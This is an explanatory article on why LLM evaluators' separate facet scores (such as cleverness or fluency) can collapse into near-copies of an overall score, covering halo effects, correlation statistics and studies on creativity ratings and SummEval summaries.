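# Homogenisation of facet scores in LLM evaluators: why separate ratings can become near-copies of the overall score when examples are supplied

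## What facet scores are and how to tell whether they differ

An LLM evaluator, which many papers call an LLM judge, is a large language model (LLM) prompted to score or compare texts. Developers use them to grade more chatbot replies, summaries and student essays than human graders could. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes judges that score texts against rubrics, both for benchmarks and as a reward signal for training other models.

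A summary can read smoothly and get the facts wrong, so a single score is often too coarse. An LLM evaluator may instead rate fluency and factual consistency separately, perhaps along with an overall score for general quality. The separately rated qualities are called facets (papers also use criterion, aspect, trait, factor or dimension). Facet scores are worth collecting only if they can vary separately. Homogenisation means that they rise and fall together so closely that they carry almost no separate information. Laverghetta, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *How do Humans and Language Models Reason About Creativity?*, reported an extreme case, in which correlations between facets and the overall score reached 0.99 once the models were given a few scored examples.

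### An invented grading prompt

> The idea below is meant to cut traffic around a school. Score it from 1 to 5 for cleverness (is it insightful or witty?), remoteness (is it far from everyday ideas?) and uncommonness (would few people think of it?). Then score its overall originality from 1 to 5.
>
> Examples: "Add a speed bump", originality 1. "Stagger the start times by year group", originality 3. "Pay pupils in cinema tickets for the steps they walk", originality 5.
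>
> Idea to rate: "Let parents book a two-minute slot at the kerb."

The facets here are cleverness, remoteness and uncommonness, defined much as Laverghetta and colleagues define them, and the overall score is originality. The three rated ideas are scored examples, and including a few of these in a prompt is called few-shot prompting. Each example carries only an originality score. Laverghetta and colleagues do the same, with one example each at scores of one, three and five. A designer could also attach facet scores.

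People add examples because an instruction alone leaves the scale vague, so one grader may give a 3 where another gives a 4. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) cites work in which representative examples tended to bring LLM scores closer to human ones, as did a separate call to the model for each criterion (separate scoring). The prompt above uses joint scoring, in which the model gives all four scores in one answer. There is no standard for such choices, and they matter. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) tested several designs on ten reasoning models and found that changing the rating scale alone could shift the measured bias by up to 0.93 points.

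If the evaluator rates an idea 4, 4, 4 and 4, the idea may deserve those scores. A problem would show only over many ideas, if the cleverness scores kept rising and falling with the originality scores.

### Correlation and shared variance

The usual measure of that tracking is the Pearson correlation, $r$. For two columns of scores $x$ and $y$ with means $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$,

$$r = \frac{\sum (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x_i-\bar{x})^2\,\sum (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

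The correlation $r$ runs from −1 to 1. For example, suppose five ideas have originality scores of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and cleverness scores of 1, 4, 3, 2, 5. Both sets of scores average 3. Multiplying each idea's two differences from the mean gives 4, −1, 0, −1 and 4, which add up to 6. The squared differences add up to 10 in each set, so $r = 6/10 = 0.60$.

Squaring $r$ gives the shared variance, the fraction of the variance in one column that a straight line through the other can reproduce. In the example, the best line predicts cleverness scores of 1.8, 2.4, 3.0, 3.6 and 4.2. The squared errors of these predictions add up to 6.4, while the squared deviations of the cleverness scores from their mean add up to 10. Originality therefore accounts for 36% of the variance in cleverness, leaving 64% unexplained. At $r = 0.99$, about 2% would be unexplained.

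| Correlation with overall score | Shared variance | Variance left apart | Typical miss when predicting the facet, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 36% | 64% | 0.80 |
| 0.80 | 64% | 36% | 0.60 |
| 0.90 | 81% | 19% | 0.44 |
| 0.99 | 98% | 2% | 0.14 |

If the facet and overall scores are whole numbers with the same mean and a standard deviation of one point each, the correlation of 0.99 in the bottom row leaves room for a one-point difference on about one text in fifty, with identical scores on the other forty-nine.

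A correlation also depends on the texts being graded. Even with the same grader, a batch that ranges from very bad to excellent will produce higher correlations than a batch of middling work. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, notes that correlation drops within narrow score bands even where raters agree closely. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, found a related effect with KR-20, a coefficient that rises when the items on a checklist rank answers alike. When Zhu held a simulated judge's error rate at 4.72% and widened the spread of quality among the answers, KR-20 rose from 0.01 to 0.68. Facet correlations are therefore best compared using the same set of texts.

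### Three sources of correlation

Some qualities really do occur together. Students who build a good argument often punctuate well too, because they have read and practised more, so an honest grader's scores for the two will be correlated.

Facet definitions can also overlap. In the invented prompt, an idea far from everyday ideas will nearly always be one that few people think of, so even a perfect grader's scores for remoteness and uncommonness would correlate. One question may be enough to cover both.

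Halo is a general impression of an item that influences the ratings of its separate facets. For example, a grader who likes an essay might give it a higher punctuation score. The term goes back to the psychologist Edward Thorndike. In *Rating the Ratings*, Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980) count his 1920 work among the first landmarks in research on rating errors. Thorndike studied how people rate other people. Raters tended to think of a person as generally good or generally inferior, so their scores for supposedly different qualities were highly correlated.

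Wells made the same observation about literary judgement more than a decade before Thorndike's paper. In *A Statistical Study of Literary Merit*, twenty graders, mostly graduate students of English, ranked ten American authors for general merit and then for ten qualities, including originality. Wells noted a tendency "to allow an individual's general position to influence his position in the qualities", and expected it to be worst for qualities that graders had only vaguely in mind, such as charm, which might end up graded by general merit. The graders could still distinguish between qualities when the contrast was stark, as when they ranked Poe second for general merit and last for wholesomeness.

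Cooper's 1981 review, *Ubiquitous Halo*, gave the field the terms it still uses. True halo is the correlation between qualities in the people or texts being rated, and illusory halo is the correlation the rater adds. Solomonson and Lance (1997), in *Examination of the relationship between true halo and halo error*, draw nearly the same distinction, between "actual dimensional correlations" and the effects of general impressions. The terms are slightly confusing because true halo is not an error, and "halo" in ordinary use means the illusory part. Correlation caused by overlapping definitions doesn't fit neatly into either category, because a flawless grader would reproduce it, yet it comes from the scoring scheme rather than from the texts.

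### Why a raw correlation cannot prove halo

An observed correlation between ratings can reflect both a halo effect and a real association between the traits. In *The Halo Effect*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that the many correlational studies of halo had not shown that it exists, because people with pleasant personalities may, on average, really be better looking. They concluded that only an experiment could show it, and ran one.

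Researchers filmed two interviews with the same college instructor, a Belgian with a marked accent, who acted warm in one and cold in the other. 118 students each watched one version and rated his appearance, mannerisms and accent. Most who saw the warm version found his appearance appealing, and most who saw the cold one found it irritating. The first group was split about evenly on his accent, while the second overwhelmingly disliked it. Because he might have smiled more when acting warm, the researchers also showed the films without sound to 34 other students. Their ratings of his appearance and mannerisms hardly differed between versions, so the general impression of him, rather than a change in his looks, had moved the original ratings.

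The same caution applies to machine graders. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, compared LLM essay scores with human ones and treated raw correlations between essay facets as mostly a product of real differences in ability, and so not as evidence of halo on their own. Subtracting whatever the overall score predicts from each facet score does not isolate the halo either. According to *Difficulties in the statistical control of halo*, this correction treats every link between a facet and overall quality as rater error, and so removes true variance along with the error.

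Observed correlations also don't follow the true ones closely. In *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?*, people rated sets of videotapes in which the true correlations between qualities varied widely. The correlations in their ratings barely changed, and only extreme differences in the tapes produced reliable differences in the scores. Because of problems like this, *Nature and consequences of halo error* concludes that applied researchers should stop using halo indices as outcome measures for now.

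That seems too strong here. A correlation of 0.99 does show that a facet column adds almost no information beyond the overall score on those texts, whatever the cause. Finding the cause requires an experiment, such as adding scored examples to the prompt. The texts stay the same, so any real correlation between their qualities does too. If the facet scores still become more correlated, the change came from the grading. It could be harmless, though, because less noisy scoring also raises correlations.

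### Attenuation

Random error in scores pulls their correlation down, an effect known as attenuation. Write each observed score as a true score plus an error, and let reliability be the fraction of the observed variance that comes from the true scores. Error adds to the spread of each column, which enlarges the bottom of the Pearson formula. If the errors in the two columns have nothing to do with each other, they add nothing on average to the top. The result is

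$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{R_x R_y}$$

where $R_x$ and $R_y$ are the two reliabilities. With a true correlation of 0.80 and reliabilities of 0.70 each, the observed correlation is $0.80 \times 0.70 = 0.56$. A reader who took 0.56 at face value would think the two facets far more distinct than they are. Conversely, if scored examples made the grading steadier and lifted both reliabilities to 0.95, the observed correlation would climb to 0.76 with no halo involved.

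The formula holds only for independent errors, and halo is precisely a way for errors to go together. If the errors correlate with each other at $r_{\text{error}}$ (and remain unrelated to the true scores), a second term appears:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_x R_y} + r_{\text{error}}\sqrt{(1-R_x)(1-R_y)}$$

In the example, the observed correlation is $0.56 + 0.30 \times r_{\text{error}}$. It equals the true correlation of 0.80 when the errors correlate at 0.80, and rises to 0.86 when the errors are perfectly correlated.

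In Zhu's data, Claude Haiku 4.5 marked short science answers against ten-point checklists, and its verdicts had a KR-20 of 0.522. Zhu then took the correct verdicts and added errors independently, at the model's actual error rates. KR-20 for these simulated verdicts averaged 0.470. The model's verdicts had a higher KR-20 because its errors clustered within answers and by question.

If errors are independent, two sets of scores with reliabilities of 0.70 can have an observed correlation of at most 0.70, even if the true correlation is perfect. An observed correlation of 0.99 therefore means that either both sets contain almost no random error or they share most of their errors. Low error is more plausible for a language model than for a person. Sunkavalli found that several cheaper models had repeat-scoring coefficients between 0.90 and 1.00 when the randomness of their output was set to zero.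 A model can still repeat the same mistake every time, so this repeatability rules out random variation but not shared bias.

### Single texts and system averages

Studies of evaluators often compare whole systems, such as ten chatbots that each answer the same hundred questions. A researcher can correlate two facets across individual answers, or average each chatbot's scores on each facet first and correlate the averages. The correlation between averages is usually higher, sometimes much higher.

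W. S. Robinson's *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950) is the classic demonstration that correlations over groups can differ from correlations over individuals. In the 1930 United States census, the correlation between race and illiteracy was 0.203 over individual people, 0.773 over the 48 states and 0.946 over the nine census divisions. The sign can also change, as it did for foreign birth and illiteracy, where the correlation was 0.118 over people and −0.619 over divisions. Kurz (2019) points out in *Individuals are not small groups, II* that Thorndike had already published a warning against confusing the two kinds of correlation in 1939.

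Averaging scores over many answers can make two facets look redundant because it cancels most of the variation between individual answers. Suppose ten chatbots each give a hundred answers. A fifth of the variance in each facet lies between chatbots, where the two facets correlate at 0.95, and the rest lies among answers from the same chatbot, where they correlate at 0.40. Over all thousand answers, the correlation is $0.2 \times 0.95 + 0.8 \times 0.40 = 0.51$. Averaging each chatbot's hundred answers divides the second part of the variance by a hundred, so the correlation over the ten averages is about 0.93, even though the individual scores are the same. A facet that looks redundant on a leaderboard may therefore still distinguish one answer from another.

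The labels for the lower level are inconsistent. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) uses "sample-level" to mean correlating scores across systems for each item, then averaging those correlations. *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (2024) uses "item-level" to mean correlating scores across items within each system, then averaging. *Direct-Scoring NLG Evaluators Can Use Pairwise Comparisons Too* (2025) pools every score, ignoring which system wrote what. These methods can give different numbers on the same data, so a reader needs to know how the correlation was calculated as well as its name.

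### Correlation and agreement

Many papers on LLM evaluators report Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha. Both measure agreement, usually between two or more raters on the same quality, whereas homogenisation concerns one rater's scores on different qualities. Kappa is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of items on which the raters gave the same label and $p_e$ the share to expect by chance, as *Reliability without Validity* (2026) sets out. If two raters each pass 80% of essays, chance alone gives 68% agreement, so an observed 84% yields a kappa of only 0.50. Alpha is one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) prefers it partly because it copes with missing ratings and different kinds of scale.

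A constant offset shows how agreement differs from correlation. Suppose four texts have overall scores of 2, 3, 4 and 5, and fluency is always scored one point lower, at 1, 2, 3 and 4. The correlation is 1, and fluency adds no information to the overall score. But the two scores never match on any text, so kappa is −0.23. Alpha is 0.71 if disagreements are weighted by their squared size. Anyone who used kappa to check for homogenisation here would wrongly conclude that fluency was distinct from the overall score.

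Such offsets are common among real evaluators. Sunkavalli's twelve LLM judges all correlated with human essay scores at 0.47 to 0.56, but their average marks for the same essays differed by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, reports absolute error as well as correlation for this reason.

Homogenised facet scores can also correlate well with human scores on each facet. Suppose human facet scores correlate at 0.60 with the human overall score, and a model reproduces that overall score exactly and copies it into every facet. Its facet scores will correlate at a respectable 0.60 with the human ones, even though it has not judged any facet separately.

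### Other signs of homogenisation

- In a factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying variables behind many scores, a single dominant factor suggests that the facets are measuring one thing; *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) ran one on an LLM judge's facet scores.
- A heterotrait-monotrait ratio (HTMT) near 1 means that scores for different facets correlate about as strongly as parallel scores for the same facet.
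- A small spread among one text's own facet scores, such as 4, 4, 4 and 4 again and again, is a sign that Saal and colleagues found in use for human raters.
- They also list an interaction between rater and person rated, where a particular rater places a particular person high or low on everything.
- A residual correlation is the correlation left between facets after a statistical model has removed the text's general quality and the rater's severity.
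- Targeted edits change one quality of a text on purpose and check whether the matching score moves, a kind of test that Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, apply to LLM judges.

These signs can give different results. In another study titled *The halo effect*, 125 Israeli managers rated outstanding and poor superiors, colleagues and subordinates on seven dimensions. The spread and interaction measures showed significant differences among the groups of people rated, but correlations and factor analysis did not.

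## An experiment on originality ratings, with and without scored examples

Laverghetta and colleagues ran the same rating task with people and with language models. Each run had one condition with three scored examples and one with none. The texts in both conditions came from the same pool.

### The problems and the expert scores

The texts are answers to the Design Problems Task, a creativity test for science and engineering that Patterson and colleagues developed. Test-takers read a practical problem, such as how to increase the use of renewable energy, and write as many new solutions as they can. Other problems concern traffic congestion, learning impairments or access to clean water. The best answers are both original and feasible. Expertise helps but isn't required.

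Patterson and colleagues collected more than 7,000 answers from undergraduates in science and engineering. At least three raters with formal engineering training scored each answer's originality from 1 to 5. Laverghetta and colleagues dropped any problem whose answers did not cover all five scores (some had no 5s) and converted the remaining scores into factor scores. A factor score estimates what the raters' scores have in common, which filters out some of each rater's individual taste. These factor scores are the experiment's ground truth, and accuracy here means a Pearson correlation with them.

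### Where the three facets come from

An answer can rate high on one of the experiment's three facets (uncommonness, remoteness and cleverness) and low on another. Banning cars whose number plates end in 7 would be an uncommon answer to traffic outside a school, but not a clever one. Staggering the start times is fairly clever but common.

Laverghetta and colleagues cite a 2008 paper by Silvia and others for the view that originality combines these three distinct facets. Silvia, Martin and Nusbaum (2009), in *A snapshot of creativity*, trace the facets to the psychologist J. P. Guilford's group in the 1950s. They report that in the 2008 project, three research assistants read more than 3,000 uses for a brick or a knife and gave each one a single creativity score from 1 to 5, using uncommonness, remoteness and cleverness as guidelines but not scoring them separately. The rating instructions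 in *Exposure to nature versus relaxation during lunch breaks and recovery from work* also explain each quality and then call for a single score.

Guidelines for a single score can overlap harmlessly, since they are all meant to help raters judge the same thing. Overlap becomes a problem when raters score each facet separately. So the theory gives a reason to expect all three facets to correlate with originality, but it doesn't predict how much they should differ from one another.

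The Torrance Tests, an established family of creativity tests, give separate scores for originality and for fluency, the number of ideas a person produces. The median correlation between the two in the test's own norms was 0.88. In *Rejoinder*, Silvia, Winterstein and Willse (2008) called such scores interchangeable. They asked whether any other field would accept a correlation around 0.90 as discriminant validity, which is evidence that scores meant to measure different things do so. They also doubted that statistical control could separate the two, because too little unique variance remains. A correlation of 0.88 leaves 23% of the variance unshared, compared with 2% for a correlation of 0.99.

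### What the examples did to human ratings

Laverghetta and colleagues recruited 80 people through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. All were fluent in English and had at least a bachelor's degree in a STEM field (science, technology, engineering or mathematics). The researchers excluded eight people who reported using AI, worked unusually fast or slowly, gave every answer the same rating or ignored the instructions, which left 72. They call these participants experts, though a STEM degree is a looser requirement than the engineering training of the original raters.

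Thirty-five of the 72 participants rated without examples. The other 37 first saw three example solutions to the same problem, with originality scores of 1, 3 and 5 but no facet scores. Each participant received 15 randomly chosen answers. For each answer, they scored originality, explained that score in a sentence or two, and then scored the facets. The instructions defined each facet and stressed that it was distinct from originality.

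The groups contributed 455 and 481 ratings. Correlations among the four scores ranged from 0.45 to 0.67, so no two scores shared more than 45% of their variance. The examples raised accuracy only from 0.44 to 0.47, but they changed how the scores related to one another.

| Pair of ratings | Correlation when people saw examples | Fisher's $z$ |
|---|---|---|
| Originality and cleverness | Higher | Not significant |
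| Originality and remoteness | Lower | −2.96 |
| Originality and uncommonness | Lower | Not significant |
| Cleverness and remoteness | Higher | 2.83 |
| Remoteness and uncommonness | Lower | −4.61 |
| Cleverness and uncommonness | Little changed | Not significant |

Fisher's $z$ tests whether two correlations differ by more than chance would explain. It first stretches the correlation scale with $w = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$, then divides the difference by its standard error:

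$$z = \frac{w_1 - w_2}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1-3}+\frac{1}{n_2-3}}}$$

With 481 and 455 ratings, the denominator is about 0.066, so a $z$ of −4.61 means that $w$ fell by 0.30. Every correlation lay between 0.45 and 0.67, which correspond to $w$ values of 0.48 and 0.81. A fall of 0.30 covers nearly all of that range, so the correlation between remoteness and uncommonness must have dropped from about 0.66 to about 0.46. This is a big drop, in the opposite direction to homogenisation. With examples, people treated "far from everyday ideas" and "given by few people" as more different than they did without them.

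The test treats every rating as independent, although each person supplied about 13 of them. As a rough guide, if ratings by the same person correlated at 0.1, the $z$ of −2.96 would shrink to about −2.0, at the edge of significance. The fall in the correlation between remoteness and uncommonness would still be significant.

Laverghetta and colleagues suggest that people without examples had to search their memories for other solutions, which drew their attention to how rare or remote an idea was, while people with examples could think about other things, such as cleverness. The written explanations partly fit this account. People without examples made more comparisons, according to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which classified the explanations. The evidence about cleverness is weak, because the rise in its correlation with originality was not significant and the two groups did not differ significantly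 in how often their explanations mentioned it.

The human facet scores are not a clean standard either. Without examples, a participant's originality scores correlated at 0.44 with the engineers' originality scores, but at 0.45 or more with the same participant's scores for other qualities. Campbell and Fiske's multitrait–multimethod approach, which Silvia and colleagues invoke in their rejoinder, compares these two kinds of correlation. It counts against discriminant validity if one rater's scores for different qualities correlate more strongly than different raters' scores for the same quality. The human ratings narrowly fail this check. People separated the facets more than the models did, but their ratings probably also showed some halo effect.

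### What the examples did to model ratings

The raters in the second study were GPT-4o-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, which date from 2024 and were the smaller, cheaper versions in their families. Laverghetta and colleagues chose them partly because they used the larger versions, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to classify explanations, and a model may favour text it recognises as its own. The researchers set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to 0, but the models could still sometimes give the same answer different ratings.

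The models rated the same sets of answers as the people had, with similar instructions and, in the example condition, the same three examples. People had to justify their originality score before they rated the facets, but the prompt asked the models for the originality score first, then the three facet scores, and last an explanation of the originality score. The originality score was therefore already in the output, without an explanation, when the models generated the facet scores.

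| Raters | Scored examples | Correlation with the engineers' originality scores | Correlations among the four ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | No | 0.44 | 0.45 to 0.67 |
| People | Yes | 0.47 | 0.45 to 0.67 |
| Two models | No | 0.60 and 0.67 | Stronger than people's |
| Two models | Yes | 0.74 and 0.76 | Up to 0.99 |

Even without examples, both models predicted the engineers' originality scores better than the participants did. Examples raised the shared variance from 36% to 55% for one model and from 45% to 58% for the other. Accuracy was measured as a correlation, so a uniform shift up or down the scale could not have produced this gain. The examples must have changed how the models ranked the answers or where they drew the lines between whole-number scores.

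With examples, all three facets also became more strongly correlated with originality in the models' scores. Every increase was statistically significant, and the highest correlations reached 0.99. Without examples, cleverness was GPT-4o-mini's weakest predictor of originality, well behind remoteness and uncommonness, but with examples that difference largely disappeared. The examples made the models' scores more alike even though the same three examples had helped people separate remoteness from uncommonness.

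Claude 3.5 Haiku showed a similar trend, but many of its correlations were weaker than GPT-4o-mini's. The 0.99 is the most extreme result, so treating it as the typical facet correlation for both models would overstate the effect. The direction of the change is the more reliable finding because it held in both models.

The two models' scores for the same facet correlated at 0.73 to 0.88. At the extreme, a model's cleverness scores could therefore correlate more strongly with its own originality scores than with the other model's cleverness scores. The human ratings had the same problem, but the gap was smaller.

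Comparing people with models needs some care because the human figures pool ratings from dozens of individuals. People's ratings contain more random error than a model's do at temperature 0, which lowers the correlations between facets (the attenuation effect). Pooling lenient and severe raters raises those correlations, because someone who gives high marks for everything makes all the facets look more alike. The data don't show which effect is larger. Comparing the same model with and without examples avoids both problems, apart from some possible change in random error, so it is the better evidence that examples matter.

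### Matching scores and the pile of 2s

The models gave most answers a 2 for originality and rarely gave a 5. If the facet scores cluster around the same value, many will match by chance. Laverghetta and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance matches. Kappa also rose sharply for every pair of scores once the models had examples.

In a made-up example, a model gives 20% of answers a 1, 60% a 2, 15% a 3 and 5% a 4 for both cleverness and originality. The two scores would match on 42.5% of answers by chance alone. With a correlation of 0.99, they would match on about 99%, and kappa would be 0.98. Over 481 answers, they would differ by a point on about five.

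The average score in this example is 2.05, so an answer with a 2 in both columns is very close to average and adds almost nothing to the Pearson formula. The correlation therefore depends on the other 40% of answers. To reach 0.99, the model has to rate nearly the same answers as unusually clever and unusually original, and by the same amount.

A constant offset between two sets of scores lowers kappa but not their correlation, so the sharp rise in kappa means that the scores became closer to identical, as well as rising and falling together.

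The kappa results complicate the claim in Laverghetta and colleagues' abstract that the models prioritised uncommonness and remoteness when rating originality. With kappa, cleverness was still the weakest predictor of originality for GPT-4o-mini, but the opposite held for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Two models are too few to support a general account of what language models prioritise, particularly when their results differ. The evidence for homogenisation is stronger, since the effect appeared in both models and with both statistics.

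### The written explanations

Matching scores might still rest on different reasons, so the study also examined the explanations given for them. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet checked each explanation for five features: a focus on the past or future, perceptual details, causal or analytical reasoning, comparisons, and references to cleverness. They mostly agreed about the human explanations but sometimes disagreed about those from the models.

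For GPT-4o-mini, both classifiers detected a significant change in how often the explanations referred to cleverness when examples were supplied, and neither detected a change in perceptual detail. Their results for the remaining features conflicted. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, both detected changes in references to cleverness, comparisons and the focus on past or future. So the examples changed the text of the explanations as well as the scores.

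The models' explanations were also more uniform than people's. They followed a more rigidly analytical structure, and sometimes a feature was missing from all of them, which never happened with the human explanations. Laverghetta and colleagues acknowledge that the low temperature may have contributed. It is unlikely to be the only reason, because the models seldom produced exact duplicates.

None of this shows how the models arrived at the facet scores. The prompt asked them to explain only originality, and they wrote the explanation after the numbers. A model could praise a clever mechanism in its explanation whether it had judged cleverness separately or had let the cleverness score follow the originality score.

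### Better prediction, weaker construct validity

Laverghetta and colleagues conclude that the models' originality scores had stronger predictive validity than people's but weaker construct validity. Predictive validity is how well a score predicts an outside standard, here the engineers' originality scores. Construct validity is how well a score measures the quality it is meant to measure. They base their conclusion about construct validity on the models' apparent inability to tell cleverness, remoteness and uncommonness apart.

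The criticism applies more to the facet scores than to the originality score. Someone who wants only an originality score has good reason to add the examples, because they bring the score closer to what trained engineers would give. But the examples make it harder to tell a student that an idea was clever but common, because the cleverness and uncommonness scores now add hardly anything to the originality score.

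How bad the facet scores are is harder to determine, because no facet had a ground truth of its own. The engineers had scored originality, not cleverness, remoteness or uncommonness. The experiment can therefore show that the facet scores moved closer to the originality score, but not whether they moved closer to or further from the right answer. If $r_{fo}$ is the correlation between a facet score and the model's originality score, and $a$ is the accuracy of that originality score, the facet's own correlation with the engineers' originality scores must lie within

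$$r_{fo}\,a \pm \sqrt{(1-r_{fo}^2)(1-a^2)}$$

With a facet correlation of 0.99 and an accuracy of 0.75, the facet score's correlation with expert originality ratings must lie between 0.65 and 0.84. A "cleverness" score would therefore predict expert originality ratings fairly well, even though it is unknown whether it predicts cleverness.

Without a standard for the facet scores, the experiment can't rule out that the most original answers in this pool really were the cleverest, rarest and most remote, and that the examples helped the models score them accordingly. But the correlation would have to be nearly perfect in the answers themselves, and people with STEM degrees who rated answers from the same pool found nothing close to that. Noise in their ratings could hide some of a strong correlation, but it would not readily explain why the examples made two of the facets less correlated for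 people and more correlated for models.

Laverghetta and colleagues note that budget constraints kept them from trying other instructions or variations of the prompt, so the result may depend partly on how this prompt was built. They also note that they used only a few examples, never varied the selection or order, and could not include several examples at each originality score. With one example per level, the LLM might rate answers as more original because they share an accidental feature of the level 5 example, such as its length or its use of technology.

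They doubt that the choice of examples could fully explain the homogenisation, because the models' facet scores were already more correlated than people's before any examples appeared. The examples cannot have caused that initial difference, but the later rise in correlations might still depend on these particular examples. A different set, or examples with facet scores attached, might have produced a smaller rise or none.

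### Later creativity studies

No one seems to have rerun the experiment on newer models by late 2026. Laverghetta and colleagues thought that the differences between people and models might fade as models improved. Later creativity research tests some of the same questions, but does not compare facet correlations with and without scored examples.

*Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used the most similar material. Six models, including GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, rated 1,103 ideas for two workplace problems and a water conservation task. The average of their creativity ratings correlated at 0.50 with the average of three trained human raters. Individual models ranged from 0.41 to 0.52, below the 0.60 and 0.67 that the 2024 models reached on design problems without examples. This suggests that a newer small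 model is not automatically an accurate judge of creativity, but it doesn't mean that newer models are worse judges, because the ideas and the human raters were different.

Lyu and colleagues also asked the models about the importance of 26 standards that people use to judge creativity. GPT-4.1 mini and Grok 4 Fast counted 20 of them as important, Claude Haiku 4.5 counted 12, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite counted 11. The first two models agreed more closely with the human raters than the other two did. This seems slightly at odds with the originality experiment, where accuracy rose as the facets merged. But a model may not score by the standards it states, and it could endorse 20 standards and still score them all alike.

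Adding information to a prompt does not always change a model's ratings much. In another of their experiments, details of a product's social, market and reputational context significantly changed people's creativity ratings of Kickstarter products but left the models' ratings largely unchanged. By contrast, the scored examples in the originality experiment clearly improved the models' accuracy but barely improved people's. Unlike a brand name, a scored example gives a model information about how to grade.

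A model asked to score several facets may not agree with human judgement on any of them. In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025), LLM scores and human reviewers' scores correlated at only 0.159, and the correlations for presentation, soundness and overall quality were similarly weak. The originality experiment's accuracies of 0.74 and 0.76 therefore shouldn't be taken as typical of LLM creativity scores.

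*Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) measured facets of creativity through separate tasks and found that the originality of associations was the best predictor of the other facets, with a mean correlation across tasks of 0.47. This is only a loose comparison, because correlations across tasks should be lower than those between several ratings of one text. Still, the result gives no reason to expect facets of creativity to be nearly identical by nature.

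The study closest to the facet question is *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026), which seems at first to contradict the homogenisation result. People and one open-source LLM rated 200 short stories, half by Reddit users and half by five recent models, on creativity and ten related qualities. People's creativity scores correlated with all ten qualities. The LLM's creativity scores correlated less strongly with them, and not at all with surprise or usefulness.

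A ceiling effect makes that result hard to interpret. The LLM gave every AI-written story 5 out of 5 for creativity, effectiveness, elaboration, fluency, originality and value. Its average creativity score for the human stories was 4.90. If it gave each story a single whole-number creativity score, at most about ten of the 200 stories scored below 5, and every correlation with creativity depends on those few. Among the AI stories, the six sets of scores are identical, but the correlations between them are undefined because the Pearson formula divides by the spread of the scores, which is zero. The rank correlations that Tutone and colleagues used have the same problem. Low correlations in these data are therefore weak evidence that the LLM was separating the facets.

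The LLM gave only usefulness a distinct pattern of scores. Its average usefulness scores were 3.53 for the human stories and 4.07 for the AI stories, with far more spread than in any other column. However, its usefulness scores for the human stories did not correlate significantly with people's scores.

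## Summaries rated on four facets

*SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) provides expert scores for separate facets, which the originality experiment lacked. The dataset contains human ratings of 1,600 machine-written news summaries on four facets. Researchers have since used it to test LLM evaluators, with quite different results. GPT-3.5 seemed to confuse the facets in a 2024 test, but two newer models tested in 2026 seemed to keep them about as distinct as experts do.

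### The human ratings

Fabbri and colleagues picked 100 news articles at random from a collection of CNN and Daily Mail stories and took the summaries that 16 systems had produced for each. The systems date from 2017 to 2019, and their summaries often contain repeated words, unclear pronouns or false statements. Raters gave each summary a score from 1 to 5 for:

- coherence: the sentences build on one another and form an organised whole
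- consistency: the article supports every statement in the summary
- fluency: the individual sentences are free of grammar, capitalisation and formatting errors
- relevance: the summary includes the important content and leaves out the rest

There was no overall score, so homogenisation would have to show up as correlations among the four facets.

Five crowd workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk and three experts scored every summary under the same instructions. Two of the experts had written conference papers on summarisation, and the third had written a senior thesis on it. In a second round, the experts could see each other's scores and rechecked any of their own that differed from a colleague's by more than two points. Agreement among the experts, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.41 to 0.71, though some of that rise may reflect deference rather than better judgement.

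Two summaries of a story about a Buckingham Palace guard who slipped on a manhole cover show how the groups differed. One contained factual errors and unclear pronouns. The other was accurate but repetitive, with the word "camera" appearing three times in a row at one point.

| Summary | Raters | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong facts, unclear pronouns | Experts | 2.7 | 2.0 | 4.7 | 3.7 |
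| Wrong facts, unclear pronouns | Crowd | 3.2 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| Right facts, repeated words | Experts | 3.3 | 5.0 | 1.7 | 4.3 |
| Right facts, repeated words | Crowd | 3.0 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 3.2 |

In the examples that Fabbri and colleagues chose by hand, the experts penalised the facet that was at fault, while the crowd's average scores barely differed between facets. Fabbri and colleagues suspected that each summary's overall quality had biased the crowd's facet scores, which describes a halo effect. The pattern holds across the dataset. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, computed alpha between pairs of facets, treating the two columns of scores as if they came from two raters. For the crowd, all six pairs had an alpha between 0.36 and 0.57. For the experts, alpha was 0.52 for coherence and relevance, 0.43 for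 consistency and fluency, and slightly negative for the other four pairs.

The crowd workers agreed with one another reasonably well, with an alpha of 0.49, which was higher than the experts' alpha in their first round. Yet the crowd's average scores had almost no correlation with the experts' averages. Agreement among raters therefore does not guarantee that they are separating the facets, or even rating the right thing.

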